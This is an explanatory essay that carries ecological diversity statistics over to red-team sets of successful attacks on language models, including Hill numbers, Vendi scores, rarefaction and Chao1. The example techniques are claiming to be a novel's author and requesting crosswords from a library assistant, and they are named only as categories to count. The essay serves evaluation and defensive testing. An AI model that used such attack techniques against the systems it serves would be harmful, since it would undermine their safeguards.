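Some ecologists, including Jost, have proposed that an evenness index should be able to reach the same minimum and maximum whatever the richness. Chisholm shows that no index can satisfy both this condition and the other four. Choosing between the conditions means deciding, for example, whether a community with one individual of one species and 1,000 of another is as even as one with counts of 1, 1, 1,000 and 1,000, as the copying condition requires, or roughly as even as one with counts of 1, 1 and 1,000, as Pielou's index implies. Kvålseth (2015), in *Evenness indices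 once again*, considers some dependence on richness probably unavoidable and not a fault in itself.

In *Does Evenness Even Exist?*, Alroy (2025) argues for abandoning the concept of evenness. Alroy removed the most common species from each of 3,095 species inventories and recalculated the scores. The rank correlation between scores before and after the removal was only 0.76 for Pielou's evenness index, compared with about 0.98 for estimates of total richness. Across pairs of inventories with similar numbers of rare species, values of Pielou's index had a correlation of only 0.09.

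These tests show that evenness depends strongly on the most common species, but that isn't clearly a flaw. Chisholm replies that a useful evenness index should respond when someone adds or removes a very abundant species. If a developer fixed the defect behind set A's common technique, the remaining four successes would be perfectly even, and a score that stayed the same would not reflect that large change. The matched pairs are even weaker evidence, because sets matched on rare species can still differ in their common ones.

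### Is evenness a virtue in a test set?

Alroy and Chisholm both see no obvious reason to prefer ecosystems whose species are evenly abundant. In the Mora forests of Trinidad, one species makes up 85% to 95% of the canopy trees, and Chisholm notes that no conservationist would try to make these forests more even. Similarly, a target with one glaring weakness may yield mostly one kind of successful attack, however well the attacker searches.

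Evenness can also fall when a tester finds something new. Adding one success with a fifth technique to set B lowers Pielou's index from 1.00 to 0.89. Chisholm proves that any index meeting the four conditions will fall when a sufficiently rare species is added. The Hill numbers for set B correctly rise, from 4 to 4.17 for order 1 and from 4 to 4.08 for order 2.

Another difficulty is that a technique's number of successes is its number of attempts multiplied by its success rate. Suppose a tester sends the library assistant 1,000 claims of authorship, of which 5% work, and 100 requests for a crossword, of which 50% work. Each technique has 50 successes, so the set is perfectly even, although the assistant is ten times as vulnerable to crossword requests. The search method can produce this balance by itself, as Ruby Teaming's does by concentrating on its weakest cells and capping each risk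 at ten prompts. Reporting attempts and success rates for each technique would distinguish how often the attacker tried it from how vulnerable the target is to it.

Chisholm's best argument for evenness is a simulation in which four species competed for four resources, with the model's parameters varying across 100 runs. Evenness, measured as the order-1 Hill number divided by richness, explained 68% of the variation in total biomass, while the abundance of the most common species explained only 10%. Evenness worked because each species specialised in a different resource, so a scarce species usually meant an underused resource. A scarce technique in a test set might likewise mean an underexplored weakness, but only if the target has a comparable weakness for each technique on the list, which a tester seldom knows in advance.

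Heavy concentration is still worth investigating. If 96% of successes use one technique, the attacker may have stopped exploring, or the target may have an unusually large weakness that the developer should fix first. Each technique's success rate usually helps to distinguish these cases. Few successes with the other techniques are weak evidence about the target if the attacker rarely tried them, but if it tried each one thousands of times, the target probably resists them fairly well.

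### Choosing q

Low orders are most suitable for finding failures. Richness rises by 1 whenever a new technique succeeds, while set A's four rare techniques together add only 0.08 to its order-2 Hill number. A developer who used order 2 to choose between attackers could discard one that had found several unusual failures.

Low orders are also the easiest to distort by accident. In the earlier example, a labeller with a 1% error rate made 10,000 role-play attacks appear to cover all 11 styles on a list. The order-1 Hill number for those labels is about 1.08 and the order-2 number is 1.02, both close to the true value of 1. For similar reasons, *The community ecology perspective of omics data* (2022) favours orders above 1 for molecular data, where processing choices mostly affect the rarest items.

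Hill numbers of high order also vary less between repeated samples from the same source. Suppose set A's attacker really uses its five techniques in those proportions and runs until it has another 100 successes. Each rare technique has a 63% chance of appearing, so the new set will contain 3.5 techniques on average and could easily contain two or five, but its order-2 Hill number will almost always be between 1.0 and 1.2.

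Alroy's simulations seem to contradict this. Each of 10,000 trials sampled a community of 100 species with abundances drawn from the same log-normal distribution. The number of species in the sample typically varied by about 9% either way, while the order-1 Hill number varied by a factor of about 1.6 and the order-2 number by a factor of about 1.8. However, the trials apparently drew new abundances each time, so some communities had a much more dominant species than others, and the high-order numbers reflected those differences as well as sampling noise. A similar problem could arise when training an attacker several times with different random seeds. Each run may end up relying mostly on a different technique, and the high-order scores could then vary widely between runs even if each run's own score is precise.

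High orders are also sensitive to how the taxonomy divides common techniques. If it splits set A's common technique into two equally frequent sub-techniques, richness rises from 5 to 6, the order-1 Hill number rises from 1.25 to 2.43, and the order-2 number doubles from 1.08 to 2.17. Testers who rely on order 2 should therefore check the boundaries of the largest categories most carefully, and those who rely on richness should check the items in the smallest categories.

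Someone training a defence might reasonably use order 1 or 2, which give little weight to techniques with a single example. No value of q is enough to support a claim that the target is safe, because every Hill number here describes only the techniques already in the set.

### Reporting the whole profile

A diversity profile gives the Hill numbers for a range of orders, usually as a curve. Orders 0, 1 and 2, together with the largest category's share, are often enough. If one set's curve is higher throughout, as Ruby's is at the orders in the table, that set ranks as more diverse whichever of those orders is used. If the curves cross, as they do for sets A and B, which set to prefer depends on what it is for.

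The slope of a single curve also shows how uneven a community is. Jost gives the example of a community with 100 species, a Shannon index of 3.91 and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.967. These values are hard to compare until they are converted to effective numbers of 100, 50 and 30, and the drop shows that a minority of species dominates. The same conversion makes ASPIRE's consequence scores easier to interpret. Gini–Simpson values of 0.475 and 0.736 correspond to 1.9 and 3.8 effective types, so one search was about twice as diverse as the other by this measure.

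Profiles can also reveal differences that average embedding distance misses. Tava's first and third training runs kept nearly the same share of their original spread, 0.64 and 0.62. The published family shares give an order-2 Hill number for successful attacks of about 1.6 in the first run and 3.9 in the third. Tava didn't publish every family's share, but the missing figures can hardly change these results because order 2 gives small families very little weight.

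Alroy sees little point in reporting several orders. In data on trees and bats across the Americas, orders 1 and 2 showed the same trend with latitude as richness, but more weakly. Alroy would instead fit a statistical distribution to the species counts and report its parameters, along with an estimate of total richness. Chisholm objects that no single distribution fits all ecological data. The approach is even less practical for a typical red-team set, which may have only six or ten categories. Alroy's richness estimator needs at least five species and three different counts, but set A has only two, 96 and 1.

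A profile also gives an author more scores to choose from. An author could calculate Hill numbers of five orders and put only the most flattering one in the abstract, and readers couldn't tell whether that order had been chosen before the results were seen. Naming the main order in advance would help. So would publishing the number of attempts and successes in each category, which takes less than a page for a few dozen techniques and lets readers calculate the Hill number of any order.

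## Diversity scores that allow for similarity

Hill numbers count two techniques as wholly different even when they are nearly the same. Suppose set B contains 25 successes from each of four techniques: claiming to be a novel's author, claiming to be its editor, asking for a crossword and asking for a word search. Every Hill number is 4, but most readers would see roughly two kinds of attack. Merging each similar pair would lower the number to 2, but it would also erase any difference between claiming to be the author and claiming to be the editor.

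Leinster and Cobbold (2012) describe the same problem in ecology. In *Measuring diversity: the importance of species similarity*, they criticize the usual indices for giving six species of barnacle the same score as six species with almost nothing in common. Their remedy is a similarity matrix, which gives each pair of categories a value from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For set B, suppose the value is 0.9 for the two false identities and for the two puzzles, and 0 for every other pair.

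### Rao's quadratic entropy

The best-known measure of this kind is the quadratic entropy that the statistician C. R. Rao proposed in 1982. It is the average distance between two successes picked at random:

Q = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, summing over every i and j

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between techniques i and j, which is one minus their similarity. If the distance between every two different techniques is 1, Q equals the Gini–Simpson index, which is 0.75 for set B. With the similarities above, Q is 0.525.

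Mean pairwise embedding distance is almost the same as Rao's entropy. If every text is its own category, the only difference is that Rao's entropy also counts pairs of a text with itself, which makes it smaller by a factor of (n − 1)/n. Rao's entropy therefore flattens as the number of categories grows, just as mean pairwise distance does.

Q can also rise when a tester removes a technique. Suppose the library tester has messages that claim authorship, messages that ask for a crossword, and messages that do both. The combined messages are at distance 0.5 from each of the other two kinds, which are at distance 1 from each other. With equal numbers of all three, Q is 0.44. Deleting every combined message raises it to 0.50, the highest value possible with these distances. A combined message is never more than 0.5 from any other message, so including any of them lowers the average.

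Pavoine and Bonsall (2009), in *Biological diversity*, showed that Rao's entropy (Q) can reach its maximum with only some of the categories present, and that several different mixtures can reach it. They also found that Rao's measure of the difference between two communities, derived from Q, can be zero for two such mixtures with no categories in common. For example, if one attacker's two techniques have embeddings at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another's have embeddings at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both sets are centred at the origin, so pooling them leaves Q unchanged. A comparison based on Q would therefore show no difference between the two attackers, even though they have no techniques in common.

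In *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, Leinster and Meckes (2015) defend the idea that removing a species can increase diversity. They imagine a forest with one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common. Adding an eleventh pine species, as common as each of the others, makes the forest even more dominated by pines, so it seems reasonable for diversity to fall. If every two pine species have a similarity of 0.9 and the oak has a similarity of 0 to each of them, the addition lowers Q from 0.240 to 0.229.

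That argument works for forests but is less convincing for someone looking for failures. A combined message might exploit a defect that neither half exploits alone, and a score that rewards deleting the message could hide that discovery. Leinster and Meckes would reply that anyone who values the distinction should lower the similarities. They give a sufficient condition: with n categories, the most diverse mixture includes all of them if every similarity is below 1/(n − 1). For three techniques the limit is 0.5, which is exactly the similarity given to the combined messages. For a list of 34 techniques it is only 0.03.

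Similarities taken from a tree-shaped taxonomy are safer. A tester might use 0.8 for two sub-techniques of the same technique, 0.5 for two that share only a class, and 0 otherwise. Leinster and Meckes show that with such a matrix, the most diverse mixture always includes every category. An extra pine can still lower the score of a forest that already has too many pines, but the most diverse mixture keeps all eleven categories and has more oaks.

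### Leinster and Cobbold's formula

Rao's entropy isn't an effective number, and it allows only one weighting of rare against common techniques. Leinster and Cobbold deal with both limitations by changing one ingredient of the Hill numbers. A Hill number averages the rarities 1/pᵢ. They replace the share pᵢ with what they call the technique's ordinariness, its average similarity to a success picked at random:

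(Zp)ᵢ = Σ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ, summing over j

Z is the similarity matrix. The diversity of order q is then

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

The sum includes only the techniques present. At order 1, the formula becomes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln (Zp)ᵢ), and at infinite order it is 1 divided by the largest ordinariness. If every pair of different techniques has a similarity of 0, ordinariness equals pᵢ and the result is the ordinary Hill number.

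In set B, a success picked at random has a 25% chance of using the same technique as a given success and a 25% chance of using that technique's near-twin. Every technique therefore has an ordinariness of 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. Because all four values are equal, any kind of average gives 0.475, so the diversity is 1/0.475, or 2.11, at every order.

At order 2 the formula simplifies to 1/(1 − Q), which converts Rao's entropy, Q, to an effective number. *AI Security Leaderboard* uses the same calculation to discount attacks with shared components.

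The formula is also less sensitive to arbitrary category boundaries. Splitting set A's dominant technique into two equal sub-techniques raised the set's order-1 Hill number from 1.25 to 2.43. If the sub-techniques have a similarity of 0.9, the Leinster–Cobbold number rises only to 1.31, and if they are identical, it doesn't change.

Dropping the middle category can still raise the score. With equal numbers of authorship claims, crossword requests and combined messages, the diversity is 1.83 at order 0 and 1.80 at order 2. Without the combined messages, it is 2 at both orders. Adding a technique can therefore lower the diversity even at order 0, the counterpart of richness.

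Leinster and Meckes proved that, for any symmetric similarity matrix, some mixture of the categories is the most diverse at every order q, and its diversity is the same at every order. Testers who disagree about q may therefore rank existing sets differently but can still agree on the most diverse proportions for a new one. This could help someone resampling attacks to train a defence, if the defence needs an even spread over dissimilar attacks.

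### The Vendi score

The Leinster–Cobbold formula works on texts as well as categories, since each of n texts can be its own category with a share of 1/n. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) presents a score of the same name, designed for machine learning, that starts from texts and uses the similarities differently.

Let K be the n × n matrix of similarities between texts, with 1s down the diagonal. The score depends on the eigenvalues of K/n. If the similarities are cosines, a program can find these by looking for the direction in embedding space that captures as much of the texts' embeddings as possible, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each eigenvalue is the average squared length of the embeddings along one of these directions. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1, so they can take the place of shares in the formula for an order-1 Hill number:

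Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended this to the other orders:

Vendi score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

They also proved that if the texts form groups of identical copies, and texts in different groups have zero similarity, the non-zero eigenvalues equal the groups' shares of the texts. Every Vendi score then equals the corresponding Hill number.

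For set B with its two near-identical pairs, the eigenvalues are 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025. The two large ones correspond to false identities and puzzles, and the two small ones to the differences between author and editor and between crossword and word search. The Vendi score is 2.44 at order 1 and 2.21 at order 2, compared with 2.11 for Leinster and Cobbold's measure.

At order 2, the difference comes from squaring the similarities. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average squared similarity over all pairs of texts, including each text paired with itself, so the order-2 Vendi score is the order-2 Leinster–Cobbold number computed from squared similarities. Squaring turns 0.9 into 0.81 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so partly similar texts count as more different.

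As a result, adding the combined messages to equal numbers of authorship claims and crossword requests raises the Vendi score from 2 to 2.49 at order 1 and to 2.25 at order 2, but lowers the Leinster–Cobbold number.

The Vendi score has a stricter requirement, which is that the matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarities always meet this requirement, but judgements made one pair at a time may not. If a language model matches the combined message with each of the other two but doesn't match those two with each other, the matrix of 0s and 1s has a negative eigenvalue and the Vendi score is undefined, though Leinster and Cobbold's formula still works.

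Cosine similarity can itself be negative, which causes a different problem. The Vendi score counts texts with exactly opposite embeddings as copies, because the embeddings lie along the same line, so a set with 50 copies of each of two such texts scores 1. On the same set, Leinster and Cobbold's formula divides by zero. Encoders rarely produce opposite embeddings, but a tester should check for negative values before using either formula.

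### A hundred texts that are half alike

In set B, the two formulas differ by at most about 15% for orders 1 and 2. They can differ far more on a set of texts that all have something in common. The table compares a set of 100 different texts, each pair with a similarity of 0.5, with a set of two unrelated texts, each copied 50 times.

| Score | Two unrelated texts, 50 copies each | 100 texts, every pair 0.5 alike |
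|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, every order | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Vendi, order 0.5 | 2.00 | 59.5 |
| Vendi, order 1 | 2.00 | 19.4 |
| Vendi, order 2 | 2.00 | 3.9 |
| Vendi, infinite order | 2.00 | 1.98 |

Leinster and Cobbold's formula uses only each text's average similarity to the whole set. In the set of 100 different texts, where each pair has a similarity of 0.5, that average is (1 + 99 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.505, so the diversity is 1/0.505, or 1.98. In the set of copies, each text is identical to half the set and unrelated to the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the diversity is 2. The two scores are nearly equal, although one set has 100 distinct texts and the other has two.

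The Vendi score reflects what each text doesn't share with the others. The 100 different texts have one large eigenvalue of 0.505 for their common part and 99 small ones of 0.005 each. Together, the small eigenvalues contribute a lot to the score at order 1 but almost nothing at order 2, where each eigenvalue is squared.

With n texts, the large eigenvalue is close to 1/2 and each of the others is 1/(2n). The entropy is then roughly

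½ ln 2 + ½ ln(2n) = ½ ln(4n)

Taking the exponential gives 2√n. The order-1 score is 19.4 for 100 texts, 63 for 1,000 and 200 for 10,000, even though the texts are just as alike. The order-2 score levels off at 4 and the Leinster–Cobbold number at 2. More generally, if every pair has a similarity of s, the order-1 score grows in proportion to n^(1 − s), so it grows faster when the texts are less alike.

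Whether 2 or 19 is the better score depends on what is in the half of each message that isn't shared. If all 100 messages claim authorship and differ only in the novel, 2 is closer to the number of techniques. If they share the novel and differ in technique, 2 misses nearly all the variation that matters.

Pasarkar and Dieng, who tested the scores on image generators, recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity, because low orders are more sensitive to rare items. They recommend infinite order for detecting duplicates. For the 100 half-alike texts, order 0.1 gives a score of 93 and order 0.5 gives 59. Scores that high are closer to a count of the texts than to a measure of their variety.

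Two papers could therefore report "effective numbers" of 4 and 19 for the same prompts. Such numbers are comparable only if they were computed with the same formula, order, encoder, similarity function and number of texts.

### What these scores add to average distance

A set of ten unrelated texts, each repeated ten times, scores 10 on both formulas at every order, and a set of twenty, each repeated five times, scores 20. Mean pairwise distance rises only from 0.91 in the first set to 0.96 in the second.

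With cosine similarities, the order-2 Leinster–Cobbold number equals 1/|m|², where m is the mean of the embeddings, so it ranks sets of equal size exactly as mean pairwise distance does. It makes differences between large values easier to see but adds no information about how the texts are arranged.

The Vendi score does add new information, because it depends on the whole pattern of similarities. Friedman and Dieng illustrate this with shapes and colours, and a similar example works for the library assistant. One tester sends 50 authorship claims about one novel and 50 crossword requests about another. A second tester uses both techniques on both novels, with 25 messages for each combination. Two messages count as 0.5 alike if they share only a technique or only a novel, and as identical if they share both.

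The two sets have the same average distance, and both have a Leinster–Cobbold number of 2. The order-1 Vendi score is 2 for the first tester's set and 2.83 for the second's. The second tester has shown that each technique works on more than one novel. In the first set, technique and novel always change together, so nobody could tell which of them mattered.

The scores can also move in opposite directions when an attacker starts to repeat itself. If 33 of the 100 half-alike texts are replaced with 33 copies of one text unlike all the rest, mean pairwise distance rises from 0.50 to 0.67, which looks like an improvement. The order-1 Vendi score falls from 19.4 to 12, reflecting the lost texts. But the order-2 score rises from 3.9 to 4.4, so switching to a Vendi score helps only if the order is low enough.

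Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, found much the same in simulations of an emerging virus variant. They took 100 varied sequences and gradually introduced copies of one new sequence. As the copies spread, the average number of differences between sequences sometimes rose and sometimes fell, but a Vendi score of very low order fell consistently, even when the new sequence differed from its parent by 20 mutations.

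In coronavirus genomes from the United Kingdom, high-order diversity scores jumped when a distinct new variant appeared alongside the old one. The score at order 0.1 did not jump and only fell as the new variant took over. For a red-teaming run, a low order would probably be better for noticing mode collapse, and a high order for noticing when the attacker adopts a second major approach.

### Sample size and convergence

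The 2√n example raises the question of whether a Vendi score converges as the sample grows. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, found that this depends on the score's order and on the kernel, the function that turns two embeddings into a similarity.

With cosine similarity, the score must eventually stop growing. An encoder that represents each text as 384 numbers has only 384 perpendicular directions, so at most 384 eigenvalues are above zero and the score can't exceed 384. Under such an encoder, no more than 384 texts could all have a similarity of exactly 0.5 to one another. In an experiment on photographs with a 768-dimensional encoder, the order-1 score had almost stopped changing by 5,000 samples.

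The other common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ (2σ²))

Here ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the embeddings, and σ is a width the user chooses. This kernel has no fixed limit on the number of directions. Ospanov and Farnia tried it on two sets of photographs, a set of videos and a collection of paragraphs that GPT-4 wrote about 100 countries. In every case the order-1 score was still rising at 20,000 samples, about the largest number for which people normally compute it. The computation needed to find the eigenvalues directly grows with the cube of the number of texts.

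The order-2 score converges for every kernel. For n independent samples, Ospanov and Farnia proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|V^(−1/2) − V*^(−1/2)| ≤ √(32 ln(2/δ) ÷ n)

where V is the observed score and V* is the value for an unlimited sample. The proof gives little reassurance at practical sizes. With 20,000 texts and 95% confidence, an observed score of 4 guarantees only that the limit is between about 3.0 and 5.6. With 100 texts it guarantees nothing. The score often settles much sooner than the bound requires, as it did for the half-alike texts, where 100 of them already gave 3.9 against a limit of 4.

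To make the order-1 score converge, Ospanov and Farnia keep only the t largest eigenvalues. They divide the discarded weight equally among these, so the total is still 1, and then apply the usual formula. They proved that a sample size proportional to t is enough to estimate this truncated score for any kernel. In their experiments, with t set to 10,000, the truncated score converged soon after 10,000 samples.

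For the half-alike texts, keeping ten eigenvalues gives a score of 5.3 whether there are 100 texts or a million, while keeping 50 gives 13.5. Truncation makes the score depend on t, the number of eigenvalues kept, instead of on sample size, so a paper would have to report t and hold it fixed.

Two shortcuts for large samples have a similar effect. The Nyström method estimates the similarity matrix from a random selection of its rows, and FKEA replaces the Gaussian kernel with a limited number of random features. Ospanov and Farnia showed that both approximate the truncated score rather than the original one. A researcher who uses either to save time therefore also changes what the score measures, and the number of rows or features serves as t.

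These remedies mostly suit collections of many thousands of items. A red-team set may have only a few hundred successes, too few for the order-1 score to level off under a typical encoder. Comparing subsets of equal size is simpler. Nielsen and colleagues had from a few hundred to tens of thousands of virus sequences a week, so they scored random subsets of 100 and averaged the results. This makes the weeks comparable, although the score still describes a sample of 100 rather than the whole virus population.

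### Where the similarities come from

All of these scores require the user to supply the similarities, and ecologists disagree about how to choose them. They can compare species by DNA, how recently they shared an ancestor, place in a taxonomy, or traits such as leaf size. A group of species can be diverse by one of these standards and uniform by another.

Leinster and Cobbold accept that diversity is subjective, because it depends on which characteristics matter to the person measuring it. They reply to the objection that using similarities makes it too subjective by pointing out that ignoring similarity is also a choice, which sets every similarity between different species to 0. In their example, strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical when a researcher compares entire genomes. The strains differ much more in the part of the genome that determines what the immune system recognises,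 which is the part that someone studying how the parasite evades immunity should compare.

An off-the-shelf encoder is like the whole-genome comparison, because its similarity scores reflect much more than technique. Masking the goal or scoring attacks by their components is like the narrower comparison. Similarity based on a tree of classes, techniques and sub-techniques is like taxonomic similarity, and any mistakes in the tree carry over into the scores.

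Another objection, from the ecologists Chiu and Chao, is that similarities calculated from traits are often high for nearly every pair, which leaves Leinster and Cobbold's diversity close to 1 and almost unaffected by q. Leinster and Cobbold themselves got low values, all between 1.22 and 1.28 in their plot, when they used genetic similarity to compare gut bacteria from two people. The effective numbers clearly showed which person's bacteria were more diverse, but they meant little by themselves.

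Encoders can easily cause the same problem, because unrelated prompts usually have some words, grammar or purpose in common. If every pair of texts has a similarity of at least 0.2, the Leinster–Cobbold number cannot exceed 5, however many techniques the set contains. A tester can rescale the similarities so that typical unrelated texts get 0, but the score then depends on the chosen baseline. For the 100 half-alike texts, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 raises the score from 1.98 to 100.

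The choice of kernel has a similar effect. Leinster and Cobbold suggest converting a distance d to a similarity with e^(−ud), where a larger u makes similarity fall faster as distance grows. For 100 texts that are all 0.5 apart, the diversity is 1.6 when u is 1 and 60 when u is 10. The Gaussian kernel that Ospanov and Farnia used on their paragraphs, with σ at 0.6, would turn a cosine similarity of 0.5 into 0.25. That change alone would raise the order-1 Vendi score of the half-alike texts from 19.4 to 54.

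Ecologists also disagree about whether identical species should count only once. Leinster and Cobbold require this, and Friedman and Dieng prove the corresponding property for the Vendi score, which doesn't change if identical texts are merged and their shares added. Two species that do the same job are redundant to someone studying what an ecosystem does, but the second is a valuable backup to someone studying how well the ecosystem would survive a disease.

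A similar disagreement arises in red teaming. Listing two nearly identical attacks as separate failures adds little, so a score that merges them is appropriate. But if a developer blocks one with a narrow patch, the other may still get through. A tester checking the patch would want to keep both, and might do better with a count of distinct texts.

Some ways of measuring similarity are better than others, even if none is uniquely right. Ecologists can check whether a proposed measure rates sites with different growing conditions as different. Testers could check whether attacks rated as similar tend to stop working after the same fix. If nobody has investigated the fixes, testers can use pairs of attacks labelled by technique to help choose the kernel as well as the encoder.

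Checking how much a conclusion depends on the choice of similarity values also helps. Leinster and Cobbold compared six butterfly species in the canopy and understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. At order 2, the Hill numbers calculated from their published counts are 3.7 for the canopy and 3.2 for the understorey. But most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus. When Leinster and Cobbold set the similarity between species of the same genus to 0.5, the ranking reversed, with 2.4 for the canopy and 2.8 for the understorey.

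They admit that 0.5 was arbitrary. But with the same counts, any within-genus similarity above about 0.2 gives the understorey the higher diversity score at order 2, so the exact value matters little to anyone who thinks butterflies of the same genus are at least that similar. A tester comparing two attackers could likewise vary the similarity between related techniques and report the value at which the ranking changes.

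## Sample size and failures not yet found

Larger test sets tend to contain more techniques. An attacker with 10,000 successes has had far more chances to find a rare technique than one with 100, so it will usually show more techniques even if both work the same way. Drawing subsets of equal size, as some researchers do for self-BLEU and Vendi scores, removes this advantage. Ecologists also match samples by how complete they are, and they use the rarest species in a sample to estimate how many species it misses.

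### Equal numbers of successes

Rarefaction gives the number of techniques to expect in a random subset of m successes from a set of n. If nᵢ successes use technique i, the chance that the subset contains none of them is the number of subsets that avoid the technique divided by the number of all subsets. Therefore

expected techniques = Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, m) ÷ C(n, m)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Hurlbert recommended this quantity as an alternative to diversity indices.

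Any ten successes from set A must include the common technique, because only four successes use anything else. If the ten are drawn at random, each of the four rare techniques has a 10% chance of appearing, so the expected number of distinct techniques is 1.4. In set B, each of the four techniques has a 95% chance of appearing, so the expected number is 3.8.

| Successes drawn | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
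| 10 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 75 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The curves cross at about 75 successes, so set B looks richer at 50 and set A at 100. Choosing m is a bit like choosing q for a Hill number, since a small m gives rare techniques little weight. The shapes of the curves are more informative than either ranking. Set B's curve is flat from about 25 successes onwards, while set A's is still rising by one technique every 25 successes at the end of the data.

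A tester can also rarefy by attempts instead of successes. One attacker may have needed 1,000 attempts to get 100 successes, and another 50,000. Matching their attempts compares what each found for the same effort, whereas matching successes compares only how varied those successes are.

### Equally complete samples

Comparing samples of equal size still understates some differences. If one attacker picks at random among four equally likely techniques and another among eight, ten successes from each show on average 3.8 and 5.9 techniques, a ratio of 1.6 instead of the true 2. This happens because ten successes represent the first attacker more completely. Its expected sample coverage (the chance that its next success uses a technique already seen) is 94%, compared with 74% for the second. If the second attacker runs until it has 22 successes, its expected coverage reaches about 95% and it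 shows on average 7.6 techniques, twice the first attacker's 3.8.

In *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, Chao and Jost (2012) compare samples at equal coverage. One of their examples uses beetles from two forest sites, one old-growth and one regrown.

| Comparison | Second growth | Old growth |
|---|---|---|
| All beetles caught (976 and 237) | 140 species | 112 species |
| 237 beetles from each site | 70 species | 112 species |
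| 65% coverage at each site | 31 species | 112 species |

The raw counts wrongly rank the second-growth forest as richer. Matching sample sizes makes the old-growth site 1.6 times as rich, and matching coverage makes it 3.6 times as rich, because 56 second-growth beetles are enough to reach the 65% coverage that took 237 beetles in the old-growth forest. Chao and Jost say their method discards less data than matching sizes does, although here it leaves 920 of the 976 second-growth beetles unused. To avoid this, they suggest sampling each site only until it reaches a chosen coverage, and testers could sample each attacker the same way.

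### The chance that the next success is new

A tester can estimate sample coverage from the sample, even though coverage depends on techniques that nobody has seen. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

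If we remove one success from set A at random, its technique is missing from the other 99 only if it occurs exactly once in the whole set. Four of the 100 successes use such a technique, so the removed success has a 4% chance of looking new. If the successes are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, their order doesn't matter, and we can treat the removed success as the last one drawn. So 4% estimates the chance that a success following 99 others uses a new technique. The chance after 100 others is the same or slightly lower.

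Ecologists call a species that occurs once in a sample a singleton. With f₁ singletons among n items, the Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next item is new ≈ f₁ ÷ n

and sample coverage is approximately 1 − f₁ ÷ n. Set A's estimated coverage is 96%, so the next new technique should take about 25 more successes. Set B has no singletons, and its estimated coverage is 100%.

The estimate depends on whether the denominator counts successes or attempts. If set A's 100 successes came from 1,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds with a new technique is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%.

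Neither estimate is precise. Chang and colleagues describe a 95% interval suited to samples with few singletons. It runs from 1.1% to 10.2% for set A and from 0% to 3.7% for set B. The usual normal approximation would give set B an interval from 0 to 0, which is too narrow after only 100 successes. The two wider intervals overlap, so the difference between four singletons and none is suggestive but not conclusive.

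Some formulas are more accurate than the Good–Turing estimate, but only slightly. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a genetic algorithm to find alternatives, which had about 80% of the Good–Turing estimate's mean squared error.

Comparing two sets at equal coverage also doesn't always determine which has more techniques. Set B reaches 96% coverage at about 11 successes, where it contains 3.9 techniques on average. Set A's estimated coverage is 96% both at five successes and at nearly 100, because its singletons increase in proportion to its successes. Over that range, its expected number of techniques rises from 1.2 to 5, so set A can have either more or fewer techniques than set B at the same coverage.

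### How many techniques are missing

Estimating the number of unseen techniques is harder than estimating their combined share, because a 4% share could belong to one technique or to a thousand. The ecologist Anne Chao's estimator, Chao1, also uses f₂, the number of species that occur exactly twice.

Suppose a source has N rare techniques, all equally rare, and a sample of this size contains an average of μ successes with each. By the Poisson distribution, the numbers of techniques seen zero, one and two times should be about

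- f₀ = N e^(−μ)
- f₁ = N μ e^(−μ)
- f₂ = N μ² e^(−μ) ÷ 2

Squaring f₁ and dividing by 2f₂ leaves N e^(−μ), which is f₀, the number of unseen techniques. Chao1 adds this to S, the number already seen, with a small correction for sample size:

Chao1 = S + (n − 1)/n × f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

When f₂ is zero, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 replaces the fraction containing f₂. This gives 5 + 0.99 × 6, or about 11 techniques, for set A and 4 for set B.

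Set A scores far below set B on the Shannon index, the Gini–Simpson index and average embedding distance, but only set A's counts suggest that its attacker has more techniques left to find.

Chao1 is a lower bound because the number of unseen techniques is larger than f₁²/(2f₂) if some rare techniques are much rarer than others. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) also treats it as a low estimate that fits the data, and argues that extrapolating richness further runs into limits that no method can avoid. The bound holds only on average, so the estimate from a single sample can be too high.

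The estimate is also very unstable because set A has so few singletons. Chao1 would fall from 10.9 to 9.5 if the next success repeated one of the four rare techniques, and to 6.0 if the next two successes repeated two different ones. It would rise to 15.9 if the next success used a sixth technique. Reporting "about 11 techniques" on this evidence gives a false impression of accuracy, and "five found, probably more to come" would be fairer.

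### From rainforests to fuzzers

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see which ones crash it. A fuzzer that finds no crashes in a week might find one soon after. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats each input as an animal and each path through the program's code as a species, then applies ecologists' estimators to the counts.

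In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. By the Chao1 estimate, AFL had found 78% of the paths it could reach after 12 hours and 98% after 24.

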